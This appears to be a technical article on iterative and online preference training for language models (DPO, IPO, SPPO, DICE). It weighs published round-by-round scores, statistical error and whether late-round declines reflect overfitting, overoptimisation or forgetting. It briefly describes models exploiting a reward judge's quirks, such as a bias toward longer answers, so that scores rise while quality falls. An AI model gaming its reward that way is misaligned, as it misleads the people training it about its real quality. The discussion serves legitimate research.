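# When to stop iterative and online preference training: signs of overfitting and rules for ending the rounds

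## How preference training is run in rounds, and why its length is a choice

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Before this stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and is usually trained on examples of good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and Anthropic used for Claude.

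Many developers run preference training in rounds. The model answers a set of prompts, a judge ranks the answers, training shifts the model towards the higher-ranked ones, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The judge may be a group of people, another language model, or a reward model, a network that scores each answer. In many reported runs, test scores rise for a round or two and then fall on some or all tests. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and most teams fix the number of rounds before they begin.

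### From one comparison to a training loss

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A is short and correctly attributes this to starch in the crumb recrystallising faster in the cold. Answer B is longer and wrongly attributes it to dry air. A judge prefers A. The prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$ form a preference pair, the basic unit of data in preference training.

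To learn from such pairs, developers need a link between choices and quality. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,A)}}{e^{r^*(x,A)} + e^{r^*(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

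If the two scores are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A's score is one point higher, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101. The formula is a simplification, because a group of judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single scale can reproduce that.

Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs. On the bread pair, this loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.31 when A scores one point higher and 1.31 when B does. Once trained, the reward model can rank answers that no person has read, which makes repeated rounds affordable.

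The language model could now simply train for the highest possible score. The trouble is that it might drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, where the scores mean little. The usual objective therefore charges for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

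Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

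This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and A scores one point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal model is 2.7 times as likely to write A as B. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it is about 22,000 times as likely. A small $\beta$ puts the target a very long way from the starting point.

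Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which trains the language model directly on pairs:

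$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. At the start of training, both fractions equal one and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.626. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes hardest on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

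This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Halving the probability of A while cutting that of B to an eighth also gives 0.626, so a falling loss does not prove that good answers are becoming more likely. The loss on a single pair also has no minimum. It keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens, so a developer training on the bread example cannot use the loss's lowest point to decide when to stop.

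### Steps, epochs and rounds

A step is one update of the model's weights, computed on a small batch of pairs. An epoch is one pass through the whole data set. A round is one cycle of generating answers, ranking them and training on the ranking. Papers often call a round an iteration, and some call it an epoch.

In *RLHF Workflow*, a widely copied recipe, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds on a model with 8 billion parameters. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair. The model then trained on the 20,000 pairs for two epochs in batches of 128, which comes to roughly 156 steps per epoch and a little over 300 per round.

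Deciding how long to train means choosing how many steps to run in each epoch, how many epochs in each round, and how many rounds. Only a new round brings in new answers.

### Offline, iterative and online training

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for offline training, in which the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. In iterative training, the latest model writes new answers at the start of each round, and in online training it does so at every step.

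Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, placed these regimes on one scale. They kept two copies of the model, one that trained and one that generated the answers, and varied the number of steps $s$ between updates of the generating copy. Offline training is $s = \infty$ and online training is $s = 1$. Ordinary rounds fall in between, with one update after each full pass through the data. In the experiments on general helpfulness, they used 1,000 prompts and 1,500 steps, with 32 steps per epoch. The model therefore trained on each prompt about 47 times, but in the online runs the answers were new each time.

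The first argument for fresh answers is coverage. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that learning the best model from a fixed set of pairs requires the set to cover the whole space of prompts and answers, which is exponentially large. The model's answers also change as it trains. After some training on the bread pair, it may stop writing anything like B and start writing a third answer, C, which is correct but padded. The old pair contains no information about whether C is better than A, but a new round would compare the two directly. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which the trained model's answers were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as they had been under the starting model. Pairs collected before such a shift no longer reflect what the model writes.

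Experiments mostly support this expectation. Dong and colleagues compared their three rounds with offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges answers against those of a strong baseline. After a correction for answer length, the iterative model won 31.3% of comparisons and the offline model 22.5%. Lanchantin and colleagues found a wider gap. With one of their two judges, the length-corrected win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training and 58.7% with online training. Updating the writing copy only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on the same problems, so fully online training does not seem necessary for the benefit.

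The coverage argument may not fully explain why fresh answers help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same loss and settings, changing only where the answers came from. Both relied on the same human comparisons, because the online judge had learned from the pairs used for offline training. Online training still reached better quality at the same KL divergence on four data sets, but neither its wider coverage nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the difference. Offline training did improve when its answers were close to what the starting model would itself write. In both regimes, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, although online training reached a higher peak.

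*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, is a clear exception. It compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online model keeps adapting to a separate reward model's live scores and so amplifies that model's biases. This may be right for that case, but it can't be the full explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model in their helpfulness tests and saw the opposite result. The reward model's quality on the tasks in question probably matters more than whether it is separate.

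### What passes from one round to the next

A round inherits a model, a reference model, a supply of prompts and a judge, and teams handle all of these differently.

Most iterative methods now continue training the latest model in each round. Some earlier work instead restarted from the initial model each time and trained it on all the pairs gathered so far. Dong and colleagues continued from the latest model, which halved the training time with no loss of quality. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), after an initial supervised stage, each model comes from training its predecessor on pairs that the predecessor generated.

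The choice of reference model has a larger effect on what "one more round" means. Dong and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues kept the initial model as the reference throughout. Other teams reset it to the latest model at each round. Take the ideal case in which the judge never changes and every round reaches its exact optimum. With a fixed reference, all rounds aim at the same target, $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ up to normalisation, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. With a resetting reference, the exponents add up, and after $T$ rounds the model is proportional to

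$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ then end exactly where a single round at $\beta = 0.1$ would. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total, so its overall strength depends partly on the number of rounds. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, so the equation gives only the direction of the effect. A fixed reference is not always safer, though. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeping the reference fixed raised the risk that answers would shrink to almost nothing and accuracy would drop.

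Prompts may be new in each round, as in the recipe of Dong and colleagues, or the same ones may come back many times.

The simplest way to judge answers is to keep one reward model for the whole run. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model does. They had the language model grade its own answers instead, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way for three rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) writes such a process as a sequence $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_T$, in which each model supplies the reward used to train the next. The loop is self-contained, and a grading error in one round can pass into the next round's training data.

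### The question of when to stop

The $T$ in that sequence is an input. Dong and colleagues' algorithm also has the user set the number of rounds in advance, then uses a validation set to pick the best of the resulting models. Which model is best depends on which measure the team trusts. Dong and colleagues reported that they could raise their AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 31.3% to 44.8%, but that scores on academic tests then dropped significantly. They released the model with the lower AlpacaEval score, after people had compared answers to some randomly chosen prompts.

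In *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (July 2024), Wang, Bi and colleagues made this an explicit research problem. They criticised Yuan and colleagues for giving no reason to stop at three rounds. Yuan and colleagues had attributed a fall in scores on standard language benchmarks to training prompts that had little to do with those benchmarks. Wang and colleagues asked whether the cause was instead overfitting, meaning improvement on the training examples that does not carry over to new ones.

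In their list of open problems, they wrote more generally that repeated rounds can sometimes make a model worse at specific tasks, and that this can be a sign of overfitting. They added that "identifying a reasonable epoch for stopping the iteration remains an unexplored area", using "epoch" to mean a round. The observation, the tentative diagnosis and the claim about the state of research are separate, and any one could be right while the others are wrong. For instance, scores might fall for reasons other than overfitting, and a stopping rule might work without anyone knowing the cause. In the following sections, we test each claim separately.

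## What happens to scores from round to round

Most teams that publish a score for every round stop training after three rounds. Within those rounds, one test score often falls while another rises, so whether a model has got worse depends on the test. In a few runs, scores fall sharply, and in others they improve until training ends.

### Three losses on the same prompts

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison, running three losses side by side in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and took about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. To avoid overfitting, they split the prompts into thirds and used a new third in each round. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, picked the best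 and worst.

The losses differ in what they ask of such a pair. Write $a$ for $\beta \log(\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x))$, and $b$ for the same quantity with the losing answer. If the judge is certain of its choice, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a-b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = (a-b-1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2$$

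DPO keeps widening the gap between the winning and losing answers. IPO (identity preference optimisation) aims for a gap of exactly one. Wu and colleagues' SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) has a separate target for each answer, so the winner has to become more probable and the loser less. In the actual runs, the targets also depended on PairRM's estimate of how often each answer would beat the model's other answers. Wu and colleagues ran SPPO a second time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model.

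| Measure | Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | Mistral, DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| | Mistral, IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| | Mistral, SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| | Llama-3, SPPO | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |
| Average of six benchmarks (%) | Mistral, DPO | 65.74 | 65.62 | 65.38 | 64.52 |
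| | Mistral, IPO | 65.74 | 66.52 | 64.66 | 64.72 |
| | Mistral, SPPO | 65.74 | 66.67 | 66.75 | 66.40 |
| | Llama-3, SPPO | 68.37 | 69.35 | 69.91 | 70.29 |
| GSM8K, one of the six (%) | Mistral, DPO | 41.93 | 40.33 | 39.95 | 32.30 |
| | Mistral, IPO | 41.93 | 43.75 | 39.20 | 37.45 |
| | Mistral, SPPO | 41.93 | 43.82 | 44.35 | 42.68 |
| | Llama-3, SPPO | 75.89 | 75.44 | 75.13 | 74.91 |

The six benchmarks have known answers and cover science, general knowledge, common sense, popular misconceptions and, in GSM8K, school mathematics. All three Mistral runs end with a lower average score on these benchmarks than in their best round, and DPO's average never exceeds the starting model's. SPPO's AlpacaEval score nevertheless keeps rising. DPO's results also differ by measure. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades 80 two-turn conversations out of 10, the DPO model's score drops from 7.51 to 7.02 in the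 first round, then rises slightly to 7.06 and 7.09.

DPO's benchmark average falls in round three only because its GSM8K score drops by 7.7 points. The average of the other five benchmarks rises from 70.5 to 71.0. IPO's fall in round two is broader, with losses of about two points or more on four of the six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an alignment tax may explain these declines.

PairRM's comparisons did not show the falls seen on other tests. In them, every new model beat its predecessor under all three losses, and the final IPO model even beat the final SPPO model. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours longer answers, since IPO's had become much longer. They had also chosen their training settings by PairRM's win rates on held-out prompts, so the falls on other tests did not affect that choice.

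### A second look at the SPPO models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) returned to this experiment two years later in *S-SPPO*. They say they implemented iterative DPO and IPO themselves, but their reported scores for both match those of Wu and colleagues to the last digit. The second paper therefore does not independently confirm the DPO and IPO results in the first.

Their new evidence comes from the Llama-3 SPPO models, which Wu and colleagues had released after each round. These models again improved steadily on AlpacaEval, from 35.69% to 42.24% and then 44.79%, with a different version of the GPT-4 judge. But their scores fell slightly on two other tests. The MT-Bench average went from 8.01 to 7.97 and then 7.93, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, went from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8. The MT-Bench drop came entirely from the second turn of the conversations,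 where the score fell from 7.73 to 7.49, while the first-turn score rose slightly.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues blame overconfident judging. PairRM often gives a near-certain verdict on two answers that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO then trains the model to treat a trivial difference as a large one. Their variant, S-SPPO, pulls the judged win probability $P$ towards one half as the similarity $S$ of the two answers approaches one:

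$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

In S-SPPO, a 95% preference for one answer becomes a training target of 54.5% when the two answers have a similarity of 0.9. The loss also includes a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. Over three rounds on Llama-3, S-SPPO scored 38.18%, 44.77% and 47.46% on AlpacaEval. Its scores also rose on MT-Bench (8.03, 8.21, 8.22) and Arena-Hard (30.0, 30.6, 31.5).

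The two papers report opposite changes on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues measured a fall from 75.89% to 74.91% over the three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the released round-three model, scored answers by strict matching, and found a rise from 76.4% to 78.2%. Evidently, a small change can appear as a gain or a loss depending on how a team runs the benchmark.

### Sharp falls in the third round

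*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports larger declines. Its method, DICE, uses no outside judge because a model trained with DPO supplies its own score, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer. DICE ranks 16 of the model's answers to each prompt by this score minus a length penalty, mixes in some of the original preference pairs, and trains for 300 steps per round.

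Chen, Liu and colleagues applied DICE to two models that had already had one round of DPO, Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they ran the same loop with the model grading its own answers on a five-point scale, and they also simply continued DPO on the original pairs. All the runs drew on the same 10,000 or so prompts in every round. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

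| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, self-grading | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr, same pairs again | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.96 | not run |
| Llama-3, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3, self-grading | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama-3, same pairs again | 18.20 | 20.22 | 21.04 | not run |

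In round three, both models lost most of the gains they had made with DICE. Win rates without length correction also fell, from 20.16% to 15.30% on Zephyr and from 30.99% to 26.18% on Llama-3, so the correction did not cause the drop. Continued training on the old pairs lowered Zephyr's score well below its starting point within two rounds but did not harm Llama-3 in this way.

Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts are the cause, since other teams had used new ones in each round, but they did not test this. They also point out that their third round is really the fourth, because the models had been through DPO before the first. They tuned two settings on AlpacaEval itself, which may slightly exaggerate the peak by favouring settings that happened to do well there in the early rounds.

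Scores can fall even when each round uses new prompts. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, ran three rounds of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a new third of UltraFeedback each time. SPIN needs no judge during training because the winning answer in each pair comes from the data set and the losing answer comes from the current model. The average on the same six benchmarks rose from 60.10 to 62.68 in the first round, then fell to 62.34 in the second and 60.57 in the third. Five of the six scores fell in round three, and GSM8K fell furthest, from 41.24 to 34.87.

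The same team's method, SPAC, adds to SPIN a DPO term computed on ordinary preference pairs. With the same training settings and prompts, it scored 63.05, 64.35 and 64.47 over three rounds. By the third round, its loss was close to zero and the gains had become small. Ji and colleagues conjecture that SPAC limits overfitting by training against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of quality. The benchmark scores are compatible with this but cannot confirm it, because they do not measure how well either model fitted its training pairs compared with new ones.

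### Runs that kept improving

The clearest continued gains are in mathematics. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model not yet tuned for chat, on problems from the MATH data set. A reward model scored each step of a solution and ranked the whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. After each round, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, checked new solutions, and the team retrained the reward model on the results.

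| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.4 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| Minerva Math | 20.6 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| Average | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 |

Only one of these scores ever falls, by 0.8 points. The problems were the same in every round, so reusing prompts does not by itself cause a decline. It may matter more that the judge kept pace with the model and that answers are easier to verify in mathematics than in open-ended chat.

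In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues dropped the reward model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, for six rounds on 8,000 problems. Its average on five tests rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, about the same as models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with full reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came early, and performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and later 1.2, and report that the more varied solutions brought further gains, so the later improvement may not be due to the extra rounds alone. The method may depend on a capable starting model, since Llama-3.1-8B gained at most about one point in their single-round tests.

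Outside mathematics, scores in the longer runs change less and in more mixed directions. Llama-3-8B went through four rounds of a self-play method that periodically resets its reference model, and its average on six harder benchmarks went from 33.16 to 33.75, 33.72, 33.84 and then 33.95. Within that average, instruction-following improved from 41.63 to 42.97, while reasoning about long stories fell from 42.32 to 40.87. When the same method was used to train a 2-billion-parameter model for safety, the model became steadily safer over three rounds, with its win rate against the starting model rising from 51.8% to 69.9% and then 79.5%.

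Scores followed a similar pattern for an image generator trained in rounds to follow both a text prompt and a depth map. The share of images that matched their text went from 84% to 85%, 88% and then 86%, and its developers report that performance peaked by the third round. The test had only 100 cases, so the drop was two images, but the error in following the depth map also rose by about 4%. Among other language-model runs, the DPO variant TPMM-DPO peaks at round two, while some iterated RLHF runs keep improving.

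Scores often rise over the rounds for the method a paper introduces and fall for its baselines. SPPO and SPAC both improve in their own papers, while DPO and IPO decline in the SPPO paper and SPIN declines in the SPAC paper. In the S-SPPO paper, SPPO is the baseline, and its scores fall on two tests. Teams have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors, and a declining baseline helps to motivate a new method. Some of the reported declines may therefore reflect settings more than repeated training. The decline in DICE is less open to this doubt because Chen, Liu and colleagues reported it for their own method.

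### How large a drop has to be

Even a model that had not changed at all would get a somewhat different score on a different set of prompts. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error of that share, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.5 points. Near 25%, where many of the runs above lie, these standard errors are 1.5 and 2.2 points. By a common convention, a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The true errors may be a little smaller because the AlpacaEval judge gives graded preferences, not just wins and losses, and the length correction also changes them somewhat.

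Scores from successive rounds are not independent, however, because each model answers the same 805 prompts. Some prompts are easy for every version of the model and others are hard for every version. This shared part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt, the standard error of the difference is roughly

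$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the 2.5 points shrink to 1.8. At $\rho = 0.8$, they shrink to 1.1.

Prompts on which both models win, or both lose, don't help show which is better, so the uncertainty in a score change depends on how many prompts change outcome. Suppose that on a set of 805 prompts, 100 wins turn into losses and 80 losses turn into wins between two rounds. The win rate falls by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{180}/805$, or 1.7 points, so the fall could well be chance. If only 50 wins turn into losses and 30 losses into wins, the win rate falls by the same 2.5 points, but the standard error is only 1.1 points, and the fall is much harder to dismiss as chance.

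The published tables give totals but not the result for each prompt, so $\rho$ can't be calculated from them. The next table therefore gives the main AlpacaEval drops in standard errors, assuming either $\rho = 0$ or $\rho = 0.5$. The value 0.5 is only an illustration.

| Run | Rounds compared | Drop (points) | Standard errors if $\rho = 0$ | Standard errors if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
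| Mistral, DPO | 2 to 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistral, IPO | 1 to 3 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Zephyr, self-grading | 1 to 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3, self-grading | 2 to 3 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Zephyr, DICE | 2 to 3 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3, DICE | 2 to 3 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Zephyr, same pairs again | 1 to 2 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

The DICE drops and Zephyr's collapse on repeated pairs are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. IPO's decline is probably real. DPO's third-round dip on Mistral, after earlier gains, could easily be chance. SPPO's third-round rise from 26.89% to 28.53% could also be chance, since it is only 0.7 standard errors if the scores are independent, though its rise over all three rounds is much larger.

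The benchmark results divide in a similar way. Given the sizes of the six test sets, their average has a standard error of about half a point, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.7. SPPO's fall of 0.35 on Mistral is well within that. SPIN's fall of 1.8 in its last round is about two and a half standard errors, and IPO's fall of 1.9 in round two is slightly more. DPO's drop of 7.7 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, is about four standard errors for that test, making it the best supported of the declines that Wu and colleagues reported. DPO's average fell by less than one point despite this large loss of one ability, so an average can mislead. Llama-3's GSM8K score fell one point in one paper and rose nearly two in the other, and both results are compatible with no change.

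Few of these papers report error bars. Chen, Liu and colleagues give 95% intervals for Arena-Hard, and the interval for a Llama-3 model that scored 32.2 extended a little over two points on either side. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call SPPO's drop from 31.0 to 29.8 on that benchmark a "severe performance collapse", but a change of 1.2 points does not justify the phrase. The fall of 0.08 on MT-Bench equals a total loss of about 13 grade points across 160 graded answers.

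The same caution applies to Tu and colleagues' gains in mathematics. The average of their four tests has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 6.0-point gain in the first round is clearly real. The further gain of 3.1 points over the next two rounds is about twice the standard error of the difference, if the scores are independent. The changes between consecutive late rounds are too small to interpret individually.

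Choosing the peak after seeing the scores adds another bias. If training did nothing after the first of three rounds, the three models would be equally good and their scores would differ only by chance. The last score would still be lower than the better of the first two in two cases out of three. A team that looked at several such curves would almost certainly find one that seemed to peak early.

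### One seed and three rounds

Standard errors of this kind measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test prompts. They do not show how much the result would change if a team repeated the training run with another random seed, which affects the answers the model samples and the order of the data. Ji and colleagues used a single seed, 42, for all their experiments. The other language-model papers give one score per method and round, without showing how scores vary across repeated runs.

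A model that Snorkel AI released before Wu and colleagues began their work gives a rough idea of this variation. It was also trained with three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with PairRM as the judge, and Wu and colleagues copied its division of the prompts. In their tests, it scored 26.39% on AlpacaEval, against 22.30% for their own third-round DPO model. The two recipes were nearly the same, yet this 4.1-point difference is twice the drop in round three of their DPO run. The Snorkel model's benchmark average, 66.31, was also higher than the original Mistral model's, but its GSM8K score had fallen to 36.77, so the loss in mathematics appeared in both runs.

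SPPO's gains on AlpacaEval have some similar support, although each late gain may be smaller than its standard error. Wu and colleagues trained a second version that estimated win rates from two answers instead of five. It scored 23.85%, 26.91% and 28.26% in successive rounds, within a point of the original run each time.

It is unclear from the more recent runs how common declines are. Scores improved in Tu and colleagues' 2025 runs and in S-SPPO (2026), and stayed almost flat in the online runs in *CroCo* (2026). Most of the pronounced declines come from 2024 experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Newer models may behave differently, but we can't tell from these experiments whether their scores would decline more or less.

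Three rounds are also too few to tell a temporary dip from a lasting decline. On MT-Bench, the Mistral SPPO model's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one round, then rose to 7.49 after two and 7.59 after three. Wu and colleagues write that they do not know why it fell after the first round. A team that relied only on this test and stopped at the first drop would have kept the starting model and missed the later improvement.

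## When a decline counts as overfitting

When a later round scores worse than an earlier one, overfitting is the usual suspect. Wang and colleagues raised it in their survey, and so did several of the teams whose runs declined. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Test scores fall in later rounds.
2. If scores on held-out tests fall while the training measure improves, the model is overfitting.
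3. So the decline is overfitting.
4. So the cure is to stop training earlier.

A falling score on a held-out test doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the test usually has different prompts and a different scorer from those used in training. In the runs of Wu and colleagues, PairRM ranked answers to UltraFeedback prompts during training, and GPT-4 judged answers to AlpacaEval prompts afterwards. If PairRM's scores rise while GPT-4's fall, the model may have learned responses that work only on the training prompts, or habits that PairRM overrates on any prompt, such as writing at length. Overfitting in the strict sense requires the gains to disappear on new examples scored in the same way. To show it, a team would have to find that PairRM's scores don't improve on new prompts.

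Researchers often use "overfitting" more loosely. Wolf and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write that models "overfit to the reward function" when they exploit its quirks. This is more precisely called overoptimisation, where the score improves while the quality it was meant to measure falls. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), attributes overfitting to training data that is too narrow and overoptimisation to a training metric that does not match the final evaluation.

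Even if the diagnosis is correct, the fourth step does not follow, because more prompts might remove the overfitting and let training continue. Stopping early can also help when the decline has another cause.

### Four measurements

A team needs four measurements after each round to distinguish the possible causes of a decline: the judge's score on the training prompts, the judge's score on new prompts of the same kind, an outside measure on those new prompts, and scores on unrelated tasks. The outside measure can be a different judge or a test with known answers.

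The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives a score out of 100 after round one and after round three, for a model that started at 50 on everything.

| Cause | Judge, training prompts | Judge, new prompts | Outside measure, new prompts | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 60 → 75 | 59 → 53 | 57 → 51 | 50 → 50 |
| Overoptimisation | 60 → 75 | 59 → 74 | 57 → 51 | 50 → 50 |
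| Forgetting | 60 → 75 | 59 → 74 | 57 → 72 | 49 → 42 |
| Saturation | 60 → 61 | 59 → 60 | 57 → 58 | 50 → 50 |

With overfitting, the judge scores the model's answers lower on new prompts than on training prompts. With overoptimisation, the judge scores both sets of answers equally high, and only the outside measure falls. Forgetting is the loss of abilities that training did not target, so it appears in unrelated tasks. Saturation is a plateau caused by new rounds adding little training signal.

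Write $\Delta J_{\text{train}}$ and $\Delta J_{\text{new}}$ for the change in the judge's score on training and new prompts, and $\Delta O_{\text{new}}$ for the change in the outside measure. If the scores share a scale, then

$$\Delta J_{\text{train}} - \Delta O_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\Delta J_{\text{train}} - \Delta J_{\text{new}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(\Delta J_{\text{new}} - \Delta O_{\text{new}})}_{\text{overoptimisation}}$$

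In the invented numbers, the gap between the training score and the outside test is 21 points for both overfitting and overoptimisation, so a team that compares only those two scores would see no difference between them. The distinction matters for stopping because a rule that ends training when the judge's score on new prompts falls would stop the overfitting but not the overoptimisation.

Real patterns will be messier than this. Mild overfitting may only slow the rise on new prompts, and several causes can act at once.

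Most of the papers with declining scores reported an outside measure, unrelated benchmarks or both. These can detect forgetting or a plateau, but they can't distinguish overfitting from overoptimisation. Wu and colleagues' DPO run looks most like forgetting, because its benchmark loss in round three came from GSM8K. The cause is less clear in their IPO run, where PairRM ranked each new model above its predecessor while the scores from GPT-4 fell. That would point to overoptimisation if the prompts in PairRM's comparisons were new. The third round of DICE has only AlpacaEval scores, which any of the first three causes could have produced.

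### Training again on the same pairs

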